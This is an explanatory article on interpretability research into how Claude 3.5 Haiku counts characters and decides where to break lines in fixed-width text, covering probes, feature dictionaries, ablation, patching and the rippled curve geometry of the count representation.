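# How language models track line length and break lines in fixed-width text

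## The line-breaking task and the parts of the model that matter

Much stored text has a fixed width. Old email archives, source code, chat logs, scanned articles and court rulings often have a line break roughly every sixty to eighty characters, because a program or a typist ended each line at the last word that would fit. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Fixed-width documents are common in that text, so the model learns to predict the line breaks along with the words.

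*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, breaks lines. A team at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published the paper in October 2025. The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. Line-breaking suits this kind of research because a few lines of ordinary code can give the right answer at every point in a text, which lets researchers compare what the model represents internally with what it should represent.

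### The wrapping rule

A program that wraps text adds words to a line until the next word would push the line past its maximum length, and then starts a new line. Let k be the line width, the maximum number of characters per line, and let c be the character count, the number of characters since the last newline. If the next word has length ℓ, including the space before it, the program breaks the line when c + ℓ > k. The newline is a character in the text, and the model predicts it just as it predicts a word.

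Gurnee and colleagues illustrate the rule with two prompts about chemical elements, both wrapped at 50 characters. Each prompt stops after the words "also called" on its third line, which is then 42 characters long. In one prompt the element has atomic number 50, which makes it tin. The word " tin" takes four characters with its space and brings the line to 46, so it fits. In the other prompt the atomic number is 13, which makes it aluminum. That word takes nine characters with its space and would bring the line to 51, one over the limit, so the correct next token is a newline. Because 13 and 50 both have two digits, the prompts have identical layouts and differ only in the element they describe.

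To get both prompts right a model needs four quantities:

- the character count, c (here 42);
- the line width, k (here 50);
- the characters remaining, k − c (here 8);
- the length of the next word, ℓ (here 4 or 9).

A person can judge most of this by eye, but a language model cannot see the page. It receives text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and each token reaches it only as an integer, an entry number in a fixed vocabulary. The integer for " aluminum" does not indicate that the token is nine characters long, including the space. The model has to learn each token's length during training, and it then has to add up the lengths of all the tokens since the last newline. Counting tokens would give only a rough estimate of the line's length because tokens vary in length. The model also needs the length of the next word, which has not been written yet, so it must predict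 "aluminum" before it can determine that the word will not fit on the line.

The line width is also hard to determine, because the text doesn't give it directly. Each finished line does set a lower and an upper bound. The width is at least the line's length, since the line fit, and less than the length the line would have had with the next word added, since that word didn't fit. Gurnee and colleagues use the opening of the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters, as a sample of their data, and one can work out line by line what a perfectly logical reader would learn about the width from it.

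| Last word of the line | Line length | Next word, with its space | Widths this line allows | Widths still possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| our | 34 | fathers (8) | 34–41 | 34–41 |
| continent, | 40 | a (2) | 40–41 | 40–41 |
| and | 39 | dedicated (10) | 39–48 | 40–41 |
| all | 37 | men (4) | 37–40 | 40 |

In this case, two lines are nearly enough to determine the width, and the fourth makes it certain. The width is less certain in the aluminum prompt, which appears in full in the archival version of *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026). Its two finished lines have 49 and 47 characters and, given the words that follow them, the width could be anything from 49 to 52. At 51 or 52, the word "aluminum" would fit on the current line. Haiku gives the newline a probability of 0.79, which seems reasonable after only two lines. Gurnee and colleagues did not try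 to measure how close the model comes to the best possible inference about the width, and they set aside many special cases in tokenization and punctuation.

### Earlier networks that did the same

Much older and smaller networks can predict line breaks. In *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015) trained recurrent networks on Tolstoy's *War and Peace* and the Linux kernel's source code. A recurrent network reads text one step at a time and carries a set of memory values forward. The best-known type, the LSTM, keeps those values in units called cells. The researchers coloured the text by the activity of single cells and found one that behaved as a line-length counter. Its activity started high after each newline and decayed slowly with every character until the next newline.

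They also had some evidence that the network used this information. Their copy of *War and Peace* has a carriage return about every 70 characters. They compared the LSTM with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the previous 20, too few to reach back from the end of a 70-character line to its start. The LSTM assigned clearly higher probabilities to the carriage returns. This shows that the network tracked its distance from the last line break, but not that this particular cell did the tracking.

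The line-breaking task was easier for the LSTM than it is for Haiku. The LSTM processed one character at a time, so a counter only had to change by one at each step. It also trained on a single book with roughly one line width, which it could store in its weights. Haiku has to count characters across tokens of varying length and infer the line width from each document.

Eight years later, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) came across the same skill while trying to sort a model's abilities into separate skills automatically, in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They used the smallest model in Pythia, a family of openly available language models. It has about 70 million parameters, 19 million of them outside the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. They collected 10,000 tokens that the model predicted correctly and with high confidence, excluding those it could have predicted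 by copying a phrase from earlier in the text. For each token they computed the gradient, which describes how training on that token would change the model's weights. Tokens with similar gradients plausibly rely on the same mechanisms, so they grouped the tokens into 400 clusters by gradient similarity.

Gurnee and colleagues point out that one cluster consisted of newlines in fixed-width text. Michaud and colleagues chose the number 400 as a setting for the clustering algorithm, so it does not rank line-breaking among the model's skills. The result suggests that a very small model predicts these newlines confidently and by some shared means, but it does not show what those means are. Michaud and colleagues said explicitly that their clusters only supply examples of skills for others to study.

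### The study's data and Haiku's accuracy

For systematic measurements, Gurnee and colleagues built their own fixed-width text. They took a varied collection of prose, removed every newline, and inserted new ones at the last word boundary that kept each line within k characters. They did this for 28 widths, with k = 15, 20, 25 and so on up to 150. The resulting text has no paragraph breaks or headings, so every newline marks the end of a full line, and a program can label each token with its exact character count and line width. The text is somewhat artificial. A real email thread, for instance, may mix several widths, and the team did not study how Haiku adapts when the width changes within a document.

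Researchers tested Haiku on 200 prose sequences wrapped at widths from 20 to 140 characters in steps of 20. At the places where a newline belonged, they measured the average log-probability Haiku gave it and how often it was Haiku's most likely next token, and plotted both against the number of lines already processed. Haiku adapted to every width and predicted newlines in the right places with high probability by the third line. We would not expect a model to be reliable much sooner, given how quickly the possible widths narrow in the Gettysburg example. Researchers have since tested several open-weight models on the task, with more varied results.

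Even a model that counted perfectly would make some errors, because it can predict the wrong word. The fourth line of the Gettysburg example ends after "all", with three characters remaining. The next word, "men", needs four with its space, so the line breaks. If the model predicted "of" instead, it would wrongly continue the line even with a correct count, because " of" takes exactly three characters. The choice of word matters less when one character remains, since no word can fit after the space, or when thirty remain, since almost any word can. Between these extremes, the model's accuracy at predicting newlines is limited by how well it predicts the next word.

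Accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well the model counts. A missed newline may come from a wrong count, a wrong estimate of the width or a wrong guess about the next word. Researchers can rarely tell which from the output alone, so they have to look at the model's internal state.

### The residual stream and the attention heads

Haiku, like nearly all current language models, is a transformer, a stack of layers that process all the tokens of a text in parallel. At each token's position, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers that starts as a learned representation of that token alone. Every layer reads from the vector and adds its result to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running sum the residual stream and described it as a communication channel between layers. It has hundreds of dimensions in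 small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, so layers can store different information in different directions with little interference.

In the aluminum prompt, the residual stream at "called" initially contains only information about that word. By the last layer, it must contain enough information for the model to choose between " aluminum" and a newline. The model's layers must therefore add information about the current line's length so far (42 characters), the width of the earlier lines and the word that comes next.

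Two kinds of layer add information to the residual stream. Multi-layer perceptrons work on each position separately, while attention layers move information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). Line-breaking depends heavily on attention because the last newline and the tokens since then are at earlier positions. Each attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head copies information from earlier positions and adds it to the residual stream at the current position.

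Elhage and colleagues showed that one can split what a head does into two parts that are largely separate. The QK circuit decides where the head attends. It turns the residual stream at the current position into a query vector and the residual stream at each position the head can attend to into a key vector, and takes the dot product of the query with each key as a score:

score(i, j) = (W_Q x_i) · (W_K x_j)

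Here x_i is the residual stream at the current position i, x_j is the residual stream at position j, and W_Q and W_K are matrices the head learned in training. The softmax function then converts the scores into positive weights that add up to one. A high score means that the query and key point in similar directions. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reports that in large language models, high scores arise when features of the query and the key line up within a few shared dimensions. The dot product matters for line-breaking because it is one of the few places in a transformer where the model can directly compare a quantity at one position with a quantity at another.

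The OV circuit determines what the head writes. It passes the residual stream at each attended position through two more learned matrices, then adds the attention-weighted average of the results to the residual stream at the current position. Suppose a head attends from "called" to the newline before it, where earlier layers have stored the length of the finished line. The QK circuit explains why the head attends to the newline, while the OV circuit explains what the head then adds at "called", which might be the line's length, a signal derived from it, or something unrelated.

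### Probes, features and interventions

The contents of the residual stream are not labeled, so the study used several methods to find the four quantities in it. The numbers in the residual stream and elsewhere inside the model are called activations.

The simplest method is a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict some quantity from the activations. For line-breaking, researchers train the probe on the residual stream at many tokens, along with the true character count at each, and test whether it can recover the count at tokens not used in training. Success shows that the count is easy to extract from the activations, but not that the model uses it or stores it in the arrangement the probe is designed for.

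Principal component analysis (PCA) can show how a set of vectors is arranged. It finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. These directions are the principal components. For each count from 1 to 150, Gurnee and colleagues averaged the residual stream over all tokens with that count, then applied PCA to the 150 averages. If a few components capture most of the variation, plotting the averages along those components shows what shape they form.

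Unlike the previous two methods, sparse dictionary learning does not require the researcher to know beforehand which quantity to look for. It is based on the observation that networks seem to represent many more concepts than they have neurons, by spreading each concept over many neurons. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of directions and approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Its training penalizes both reconstruction errors and the use of too many directions. The learned directions are called dictionary features, and many of them respond to something a person can name. For this task, a useful feature might be active only when the current line has reached a certain length.

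The features in Gurnee and colleagues' study come from a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. An ordinary sparse autoencoder covers one layer, so a character count that persists in the residual stream through ten layers would show up as ten sets of near-duplicate features. A crosscoder learns one dictionary shared across several layers. In the "weakly causal" form that the team trained on Haiku, each feature reads from a single layer and helps to reconstruct that layer and the later ones. Their dictionary has 10 million features, the great majority of which are presumably unrelated to line breaks.

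*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes attribution graphs, which show how features work together on one prompt. The nodes of a graph are the active features, the input tokens, the possible outputs, and error terms for what the dictionary does not reconstruct. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so the researchers prune it, typically cutting the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains.

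Gurnee and colleagues computed such a graph for the aluminum prompt, and it follows the wrapping rule quite closely. Features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line feed into features for the distance from the line's limit. These distance features and features for the planned next word, "aluminum", together activate features that raise the probability of a newline. The team learned which quantities to look for largely from graphs like this one.

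An attribution graph is closer to a hypothesis than a proof, because it describes a substitute for the model, built from dictionary features, that may reach the same output by a different route. Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by perturbing features in the underlying model and found effects broadly consistent with the graphs, with some deviations. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which announced free software for making these graphs on open-weight models, also describes them as revealing a model's steps only in part. The original method takes each head's attention pattern as given, so it traces what a head moved but doesn't explain why the head attended there. For line-breaking, that would hide any comparison made in a QK circuit. Kamath and colleagues extended the method to explain attention patterns in terms of features, and the line-breaking study relies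 on that extension.

The remaining two methods test cause and effect by changing the model's activations while it runs. Ablation means removing part of the activations, such as a head's output or a small set of directions in the residual stream, and measuring which predictions get worse. If certain directions hold the character count and little else, removing them should hurt newline predictions but barely affect predictions of other tokens. The control is removing the same number of randomly chosen directions.

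Patching replaces an activation instead of deleting it. The replacement comes from another input or an average over many inputs, so a researcher can change one quantity while keeping the prompt the same. In the aluminum prompt, a researcher can replace the average activation for a count of 42 with the average for another count. If the model bases its decision on what is stored there, a low enough count should make it write "aluminum" on the current line. Under the wrapping rule, a count of 41 is low enough, since 41 + 9 = 50, but a model whose count is somewhat imprecise would probably need a larger change.

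## Finding the character count inside the model

### What a linear probe can show

The simplest probe for the character count is a linear regression. It learns one weight for each entry of the residual stream vector x, plus a constant, and predicts the count as

ĉ = w · x + b

Gurnee and colleagues fitted such a probe to Haiku's residual stream after layer 1, the second layer, since numbering starts at zero. The probe accounted for 98.5% of the variance in the true counts (R² = 0.985). If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, its typical error would be about five characters. Two layers are therefore enough for Haiku to compute roughly how far along the line each token is.

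A high R² means that the vectors are in order and evenly spaced along some direction, but it doesn't show how they vary in all the others. The probe therefore can't establish that the model represents the count by moving the vector a fixed distance along a single "count direction" with every character, because very different arrangements would give the same result. Suppose the model gave each of the 150 counts its own direction, at right angles to all the others, with unit vectors v₁ to v₁₅₀. These vectors are nowhere near a straight line, yet the weights w = 1·v₁ + 2·v₂ + … + 150·v₁₅₀ recover every count exactly, since w · v_c = c. Similarly, if the vectors lay on a helix with coordinates (cos θ, sin θ, θ), a probe that read only the height would be perfect while missing the other two dimensions.

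*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) describes a similar case in how three open-weight models represent the order of magnitude of numbers in text. Linear probes fitted the training data with an R² above 0.93 in every model. But the average activations for the different magnitudes showed no clear order, and in the two models with available feature dictionaries, none of the twenty features most sensitive to magnitude rose or fell steadily with it. The probes' R² was only 0.54 to 0.69 on held-out data, so overfitting explains part of their close fit to the training data.

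Gurnee and colleagues had themselves started with one-dimensional regression probes, and made little progress until dictionary features led them to a better description.

### Four descriptions of one representation

The paper describes Haiku's representation of the character count in four ways. Each gives a different kind of estimate from a residual stream vector x and suits a different task.

| Description | Estimate of the count | Main use |
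|---|---|---|
| Ten dictionary features | The ten activities f₁(x), …, f₁₀(x) | Getting oriented |
| A six-dimensional subspace | π(x), the projection of x onto the subspace | Removing or changing the count |
| The counting curve inside the subspace | The point on the curve nearest to π(x), with the length of π(x) as a measure of confidence | Understanding how the model builds the count and compares it with the line width |
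| 150 logistic probes | A probability for each count from 1 to 150 | Analysing the QK and OV circuits of single heads |

In the attribution graph for the aluminum prompt, the team first found two features active at "called" that seemed to respond to position in the line, one at counts of about 35 to 55 and the other at about 45 to 65. (The count at "called" is 42, so these ranges are approximate.) To find more, they averaged every feature's activity at each count, looked for features whose averages varied smoothly and strongly with the count, and found ten.

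Each of the ten features is active over one stretch of the line, where its activity rises to a peak and then falls. The stretches overlap, so for most counts two features are active. The stretches also get wider as the count goes up, which makes counts of 10 and 15 easier to tell apart from the features' activity than 110 and 115. A replication on open-weight models, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), also found hill-shaped features, with peaks spread over nearly the whole line.

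If a feature is at half its maximum, the character count could be below or above the value where that feature peaks. The count is below the peak if the neighbouring feature that peaks earlier in the line is also active, and above it if the later neighbour is. The relative strengths of the two active features then locate the count more precisely.

One can write down an idealized version. Say two neighbouring features have activities cos φ and sin φ, where φ grows from 0° to 90° as the count moves from the first feature's peak to the second's. Each feature has a decoder direction, d₁ or d₂, which the dictionary multiplies by the feature's activity when it rebuilds the activation. Together the two features give

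x̂ = cos φ · d₁ + sin φ · d₂

This point moves along an arc from d₁ at 0° to d₂ at 90°. The next pair of features covers the next arc, so ten features can trace a continuous path that fits all 150 counts, although only two or three are active at any point on it.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement tiling in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. In principle, a dictionary could cover a curve with one fixed group of features, using all of them along the whole curve and having just enough to span the dimensions it occupies. If the dictionary has more features than that, it can instead assign different features to different stretches. Haiku's ten features for a curve that occupies six dimensions fit that account. Bhalla and colleagues found that dictionaries often mix the two solutions untidily in practice, so Haiku's count features look like an unusually clean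 case.

Gurnee and colleagues suspected a continuous curve because the features' activities overlap, and they looked for it without using the features. They averaged the activations for each of the 150 counts, this time at layer 2, and found that six principal components capture 95% of the variance. These six directions make up the subspace in the table. Plotted along the first three, the averages look much like a helix, and along the next three they form a more complicated twist. The curve bends through six dimensions but is itself one-dimensional, because the count alone determines a position on it. The next section explains the bends. The team then rebuilt the activations from the ten features alone and averaged those. The rebuilt curve stayed close to the original, with slight kinks near the feature directions.

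The 95% figure describes the averages. Individual tokens vary more, because averaging over many tokens with the same count cancels most of their other differences, such as meaning. As Bassi and Tomar point out, PCA on such averages shows where the centre of each group lies but not how tightly the tokens cluster around it. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that in the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B, three components hold 96.8% of the variance of the averages, while an idealized helix accounts for only 69% of the variance across individual tokens.

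Averaging also preserves anything that consistently occurs with the count. In the wrapped text, a count of 140 can only occur on a line at least that long, so the average for 140 may reflect the document's wide lines as well as the high count. Some of Haiku's features do respond to both. They are active over one range of counts, but more strongly at certain line widths.

The logistic probes treat the counts as 150 separate categories. Each count has its own weight vector, and a softmax turns the 150 scores into probabilities:

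p = softmax(Px)

where the rows of P are the weight vectors. A single regression has to rise steadily in one direction. Here each probe can respond most strongly at its own count and less on either side, so the method doesn't presuppose a straight line. As with the features, the range each probe responds to widens at higher counts. Six principal components hold 82% of the variance of the weight vectors. That is less than the 95% for the averages, possibly because the probes also fit some noise in individual tokens.

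After layer 1, these probes have a root mean squared error of about 5 characters, so they could easily estimate a true count of 42 as 38 or 46. This is a large error for line-breaking, where one character can determine whether the next word fits. Gurnee and colleagues attribute it to noise in the representation itself, which would fit with the features' wide ranges. But the error only measures how well this kind of probe can extract the count at this layer. The representation gets sharper over the next few layers, so the model may have a better count by the time it needs one.

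### Removing and replacing the count

All the evidence so far comes from reading the model's activations, which can't show that the model uses the count. The six-dimensional subspace is the most convenient description for testing this, because one can remove or change its contents without altering the rest of the residual stream.

For the ablation, Gurnee and colleagues took the top k principal components of the averages and set the activations along them to zero at a single early layer. If the columns of a matrix U are those k directions, the ablated vector is

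x′ = x − UUᵀx

They then measured how much removing the count subspace raised the model's loss, separately for newlines and for all other tokens. The loss is the negative log-probability of the correct next token, so it rises when predictions get worse. For comparison, they also removed a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Removing the count subspace had a large effect only where the next token was a newline.

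The random subspace is a fairly weak control. Activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a few directions chosen at random from a very large number will contain almost none of that variation, so removing nearly any set of high-variance directions would do more damage. The contrast between newlines and other tokens is stronger evidence, since removing directions of general importance would have hurt predictions of both. Todd and colleagues also found that line-breaking in Llama got worse when they removed the count's directions but not when they removed random ones. In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari found that the ablation harms a small model only after the curve has begun to form during training.

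Ablation shows that the model needs something in the subspace. To test whether that something is the count, Gurnee and colleagues changed it to a different value, using the aluminum prompt. Let a be the activation at "called", where the true count is 42, and let μ_c be the average activation over all tokens with count c. The patched activation is

a_patched = a − μ₄₂ + μ_c

This subtracts what is typical of tokens at count 42 and adds what is typical of tokens at count c. Whatever is particular to this token, including that it is the word "called", stays in place. The team repeated the patch for a range of values of c.

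Replacing one average with another moves the activation from one point on the curve to another. Each of the ten features, however, covers only one stretch of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues explain that turning a single feature up or down tends to push the activation off the curve instead of along it, so the result may not correspond to any count.

The patch has to cover more than one token and more than one layer. In the attribution graph, position features influenced the output from both "also" and "called", so the team patched both tokens and set the count at "also" six characters lower than at "called" to keep them consistent. The true gap is seven, counting the space, but the representation is too noisy for one character to matter much. They applied the patch at three adjacent early layers. If only one layer were patched, attention heads in the following layers could partly restore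 the true count from the unchanged tokens earlier in the line.

They ran the experiment in two versions. The first swapped the entire average vector. The second swapped only the part inside the six-dimensional subspace:

a_patched = a + UUᵀ(μ_c − μ₄₂)

The second version was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. This is plausible because the vector μ_c − μ₄₂ connects two points on the curve, and the curve lies almost entirely within the six-dimensional subspace. Projecting the vector onto that subspace therefore removes little of it.

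This experiment is narrower than the ablation because it used only one prompt. In that prompt, "aluminum" is one character too long for the line, so the decision is close. That makes the effect of a changed count easy to see, but the experiment can't show how precisely the decision follows the count in other texts and at other line widths.

### Whether the subspace holds only the count

These tests assume that the six directions represent only the character count, which isn't a safe assumption in general. When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, some of the features must overlap, which researchers call superposition. The count's subspace could therefore contain parts of other features. Ablating the subspace would remove those parts too, and their loss might cause some of the damage to newline predictions.

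Gurnee and colleagues raise this objection themselves. They reply that the count subspace is "densely active", so it is poorly suited to sharing dimensions with other features. Two features can share dimensions with little interference if they are rarely active at the same time, such as two unrelated, uncommon topics. But every token in wrapped text has a character count, so the subspace is always in use. Any other feature in the same directions would disturb the count whenever it was active, so training should tend to put such features in different directions.

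*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) provides some independent support for this. It studies features that are active on more than a tenth of all tokens. Sun and colleagues removed the directions these dense features occupy in Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, and trained a new dictionary on what was left. The new dictionary had far fewer dense features, but removing the directions of an equal number of sparser features did not have this effect. Constantly active signals therefore seem to belong to a particular part of the residual stream. Several of the dense features tracked position from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text, and Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because position is relevant to every prediction.

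But the study also found other dense signals, including ones for the first letter of the next token, parts of speech, and how uncertain the model's prediction is. The character count is represented alongside signals like these at every token, and their density alone doesn't guarantee that they occupy separate directions. The argument also works best for the study's own data, where no token is more than 150 characters from a newline. A paragraph of ordinary prose can run to a thousand characters without a newline, far beyond the range of the ten features, and the same directions might be available for other purposes there.

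The ablation result is better evidence than the argument from density, because removing the six directions had no large effect on predictions of ordinary words, at least in wrapped prose.

Patching a subspace carries a different risk, which *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes: the patch may change the output through a pathway that the model wasn't using. Consider two directions at right angles, n and r. The two inputs differ by an amount δ along n, but later layers ignore n. Later layers do read r, but the inputs don't differ along it. Now patch along the direction halfway between them, v = (n + r)/√2. The patch adds

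vvᵀ(δn) = (δ/2)n + (δ/2)r

It therefore changes r, even though the inputs have the same r, and this change affects later layers. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model uses v to represent whatever differs between the inputs.

A useful check is to compare the patch with one that replaces the whole activation. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites an example from the earlier work in which patching one such direction reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer gave −8% on the same measure. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a direction that the earlier work did validate also had a larger effect than the full patch.

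The count patch is unlikely to work in this misleading way. In the example, projecting onto v turns a difference along n into a very different vector. But the count subspace contains nearly all of the variation between the averages, so projecting onto it barely changes the difference between the averages for two counts. Gurnee and colleagues also chose the six directions for the variance they capture, not for their effect on the output, and they ran the patch with the entire average vector as well.

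### The resemblance to place cells

Gurnee and colleagues compare the count features to place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that are active when an animal is in a particular location. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported the first few place cells, which they found in rats, in the early 1970s. According to the review *Hippocampal Remapping and Its Entorhinal Origin*, a place cell typically has one or two such locations, called place fields.

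The closest parallel comes from animals on a straight track. *Internally generated time in the rodent hippocampus is logarithmically compressed* discusses experiments in which researchers moved a reward box along the track. Many place fields moved with it, so the cells were tracking how far the animal had travelled since leaving the box. The fields were also narrower and more numerous near the box than further away. Haiku's count features follow much the same pattern, with a newline in place of the box and characters in place of distance. *State transitions in the statistically stable place cell population* reports that place fields in large enclosures also grow with distance from the wall. *Topographic numerosity maps cover subitizing and estimation ranges* describes a similar effect in the human brain, where areas that respond most strongly to larger numbers also respond to a wider range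 of numbers.

The relation between the features and the curve also has a counterpart in neuroscience. *Three types of remapping with linear decoders* models an animal's position on a track as an angle on a circular path in a low-dimensional space. Each neuron has an axis in that space, and its place field is the part of the track where the path lines up with the axis.

Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that the likeness has limits. Place cells can change their fields completely when an animal enters a new environment. In *Place Cells in Head-Fixed Mice Navigating a Floating Real-World Environment*, researchers moved mice between two circular tracks with different cues. Of the 58 cells with place fields on both tracks, only 3% kept their fields in the same location. Haiku's count features, by contrast, cover much the same ranges from one document to the next, apart from those that prefer certain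 line widths. Place cells also often have several fields in larger spaces, as Park, Dvorak and Fenton found in rats in *Ensemble Place Codes in Hippocampus* (2011). Each count feature covers a single stretch of the line.

Place cells and count features also differ in how researchers find them. A place cell is a physical neuron whose activity they can record, while a count feature is a direction picked out by a learning algorithm with a penalty for using many features at once. That penalty may encourage features that each cover a short range, so some of the resemblance could come from the method. The curve is less likely to come from the method, because it appears in the average activations without any dictionary.

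## Why the count lies on a rippled curve

### Room and resolution

Haiku stores the 150 counts on a curve that bends through six dimensions, rather than along a single direction or with a separate direction for each count. Gurnee and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between the limited room in the residual stream and the need to tell nearby counts apart.

Giving each count its own direction would make all the counts equally distinct, but it would take 150 dimensions to represent one quantity. Gurnee and colleagues add that this arrangement would be vulnerable to noise. They don't explain why, but one likely reason is that the directions would be at right angles, so the vector for 42 would be no closer to the vector for 43 than to the one for 120. Noise could then cause a large error in the count as easily as a small one.

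A single direction has the opposite problem. Suppose neighbouring counts lie a distance δ apart on a straight line. The model can only distinguish them if δ is larger than the noise. The vectors for 1 and 150 are then 149δ apart, so some of the vectors must be very long. Transformers handle such a range of lengths badly, partly because most layers rescale the residual stream to a standard length before reading it. Only the vector's direction then matters, and moving along a straight line can never turn a vector by more than 180° in total. The turns are also very uneven. If the line passes the origin at a distance of 10δ, and the nearest point represents a count of zero, the angle at count c is arctan(c/10). Going from 1 to 2 turns the vector by 5.6°, but going from 149 to 150 turns it by less than 0.03°.

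On a curve, the vectors can have similar lengths and still point in clearly different directions. The more a curve bends, the more of it fits on a sphere of a given size, which leaves more space between neighbouring counts. By the same argument, a quantity with a smaller range needs fewer dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues found this for the characters remaining, which Haiku stores in a smaller subspace than it uses for the character count.

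### Ringing

Measuring how similar the vectors for different counts are shows how the curve bends. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors after scaling both to length one. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

The average activations for neighbouring counts are highly similar. The similarity falls as the counts get further apart until it is negative, then becomes positive again at greater distances. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing, a term from signal processing for the oscillation that follows a sharp peak.

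The weight vectors of the 150 logistic probes show the same pattern, and so do the decoder directions of the dictionary features. The probes' responses to text also show ringing. A probe's response falls off on either side of its own count, then partly recovers further out. A heat map of probes against counts therefore has a bright diagonal with two faint bands on each side.

One of the earliest rippled curves was found in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Its learned vectors for token positions formed a rippled helix, and the similarities between them showed ringing.

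### Deriving the ripples

Gurnee and colleagues show that ringing follows from squeezing a simple pattern of similarity into too few dimensions. They place the counts at n points on a circle to avoid dealing with endpoints, and let f(p − q) be the desired similarity between points p and q. This similarity is high for close neighbours, near zero for all other pairs, and the same in both directions.

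These target similarities form an n × n matrix X, with entries X_pq = f(p − q). Each row is a copy of the row above, shifted by one place, which makes X a circulant matrix. The eigenvectors of a matrix are the vectors that it only rescales, and the scaling factors are its eigenvalues. For a circulant matrix, the eigenvectors are waves. Take a cosine wave that goes through m full cycles around the circle, so that its value at point q is cos(ωq) with ω = 2πm/n. Multiplying it by X gives

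Σ_q f(p − q) cos(ωq) = λ_m cos(ωp), where λ_m = Σ_d f(d) cos(ωd)

This follows from writing q as p + d and expanding cos(ωp + ωd), where the sine terms cancel because f is symmetric. The sine wave of the same frequency is also an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue, so the slow waves come in pairs, except for the constant (m = 0). These waves are called Fourier modes.

Matching X exactly may take as many dimensions as there are points. With only k dimensions, the closest least-squares match keeps the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. If f has a single smooth peak, these eigenvectors are the slowest waves. Gurnee and colleagues' example reduces 150 dimensions to five, which leaves the constant, one pair of waves that cycles once around the circle, and one pair that cycles twice.

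The effect is easiest to see if all five eigenvalues are equal. The point at angle t then has the coordinates

v(t) = (1, √2 cos t, √2 sin t, √2 cos 2t, √2 sin 2t) / √5

and two points separated by an angle t have similarity

s(t) = (1 + 2 cos t + 2 cos 2t) / 5

| Separation t | 2 cos t | 2 cos 2t | Similarity s(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 60° | 1 | −1 | 0.2 |
| 90° | 0 | −2 | −0.2 |
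| 120° | −1 | −1 | −0.2 |
| 180° | −2 | 2 | 0.2 |

The target similarity drops to zero and stays there. With five waves, the actual similarity crosses zero at 72°, reaches a minimum of −0.25 near 104° and is positive again on the far side of the circle. Faster waves would have cancelled these swings, but the space has too few dimensions to include them.

The same coordinates explain the ripples. The first cosine and sine trace a plain circle. If we use one wave of the second pair as the height, the circle rises and falls twice, like the seam of a baseball. Although all the vectors have length one, the ripples make the curve 41% longer than a plain circle of radius one, so neighbouring counts are 41% further apart. A third pair of equal weight would make the curve twice as long as the plain circle.

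### Sliding the curve along itself

A single linear map can also move every point along the Fourier curve by the same amount. The map from v(t) to v(t + α) leaves the constant unchanged, rotates the first pair of coordinates by α and rotates the second pair by 2α. These rotations don't depend on t. If the 150 counts were evenly spaced around the circle, α = 12° would take each count to the one five higher.

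For most curves that bend this much, no linear map slides every point to its successor. In five dimensions, choosing where five independent vectors go determines the whole linear map. So some linear map always takes five independent points on the curve to their successors, but on an arbitrary curve that map would generally send the other 145 points to the wrong places. Gurnee and colleagues report that Haiku's counting curve does allow this sliding, and that some attention heads use it to compare the character count with the line width.

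### A simulation and the fit to Haiku

The derivation gets its ripples by discarding eigenvectors, but Gurnee and colleagues also produced ripples in a physical simulation that doesn't use eigenvectors. It places 100 points, numbered in a ring, on a sphere in six dimensions. Each point attracts the six nearest points on either side of it in the numbering and repels all the others. Gurnee and colleagues chose this range to match the typical error of their probes. The points move under these forces, with some damping, and the program puts them back on the sphere after every small step.

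The points settle into a rippled closed curve, and their similarity matrix shows two rings. Adding dimensions or narrowing the zone of attraction makes the curve bend more and the ringing stronger. In three dimensions, the curve again takes the shape of a baseball seam, although the points can get stuck in poor arrangements. The force law is worth checking before rebuilding the simulation, because the formula in the appendix gives no attraction at the third neighbour and repulsion from the fourth to the sixth.

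Crowding is therefore enough to produce ripples and ringing. It doesn't explain the sliding, which the simulated curves generally don't allow, so Haiku's curve is more like the Fourier construction. Gurnee and colleagues measured the similarity by comparing Fourier components with principal components, which capture the most variance possible. The Fourier components explained at most 10% less variance.

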